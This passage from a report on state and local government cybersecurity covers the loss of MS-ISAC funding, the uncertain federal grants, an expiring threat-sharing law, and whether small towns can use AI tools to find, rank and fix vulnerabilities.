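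MS-ISAC has lost its federal funding and now charges for membership. Jain said that it and its sister network for election offices were likely to lose about two-thirds of their state and local members, mostly the smaller ones. In the NASCIO and Deloitte survey, 24% of states said they turned to MS-ISAC when responding to an incident, down from 57% in 2024. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*, that Senator Mark Warner had introduced a bill to restore the funding.

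For a time, states couldn't use the federal grants to pay the new MS-ISAC membership fees. Maine turned down about $130,000 in federal security money because of this and other conditions, according to Jain. Grants can now pay for membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. But the self-assessment that Tennessee used to measure its progress no longer exists, Ahern said, so the state will struggle to extend its record beyond 2025.

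The future of the grants is uncertain. Congress created the programme in 2021, and states must spend at least 80% of the money on local governments. In June 2026 associations of state and local governments asked the Senate for $300 million a year, and members of both houses had introduced bills to continue the programme until 2033, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that in November officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew it. Unreliable funding was also a main concern of state technology chiefs, according to a NASCIO report covered in StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026).

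Uncertainty about funding is itself harmful because monitoring is sold by subscription. A firewall that a town bought with a grant keeps working for years after the grant ends, but monitoring stops when nobody pays the bill. One security chief told NASCIO and Deloitte that local governments were slow to join because they doubted the money would last.

Another federal law protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If the law lapses, companies may become more reluctant to pass on warnings that states and towns could use.

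### Can a town use defensive AI?

The models that worry state officials could also help them find weaknesses before criminals do. In May 2026, 14 states led by New York asked AI companies to consider state and local governments when releasing powerful models. Ahern complained that federal agencies and a few large companies were getting the best defensive tools while states had few ways to obtain them. Access has improved somewhat. Axios reports that OpenAI opened its programme for security defenders to state and local governments, and that Anthropic released a test version of its Claude Security product to all its customers.

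On 3 September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments and infrastructure operators of different sizes. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm weaknesses, decide which to fix first and get help fixing them. The centre promised to publish guidance and lessons from the pilot, but its announcement gave no results or number of participants. Because OpenAI stands to gain customers, an independent evaluation would be more credible than the partners' own account.

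Many people doubt that such tools will help the places that need them most. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security told Axios that a small organisation's technology chief might also be the school nurse, or the town clerk's grandson. Jain warned that local teams may be too stretched to fix the flaws that AI finds. Atlanta, for example, already had a long list of severe vulnerabilities from its monthly scans before the SamSam attack, and a better scanner would only have made the list longer.

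The objection is strong against tools that only find flaws. Suppose a town's scanner lists 200 weaknesses and its one technician can fix ten a month. If AI finds another 300, the technician has 50 months of work instead of 20, and new flaws will keep appearing. But if AI can correctly pick out the ten that an outsider could use to reach the payroll system or the backups, the technician could fix those in the first month. The OpenAI pilot includes this kind of sorting, which is the part of the pilot most worth following. If the AI sorts the flaws wrongly, a technician who trusts the list may leave the most dangerous one until last.

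AI agents might also make the repairs themselves. This would suit simple jobs, such as closing an unused remote login. It would be riskier on the decades-old systems that many towns run, where an update can break billing software that no one there still understands. A town would need working backups before letting an agent change anything important, but towns without staff to fix flaws may well lack staff to test backups.

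Small towns could benefit more from AI used by their suppliers or state governments than from using it themselves. A supplier that uses AI to find and fix a flaw in billing software it hosts can protect hundreds of towns without any of them installing an update. A state monitoring team can use AI to sort alerts from towns that cannot hire an analyst. NASCIO and Deloitte found that 23 states were using generative AI in their security work and that nearly all the others planned to. But only about a fifth of states were fully or partly moving towards a system that also covers local governments, so towns in most states still have to find their own technicians.
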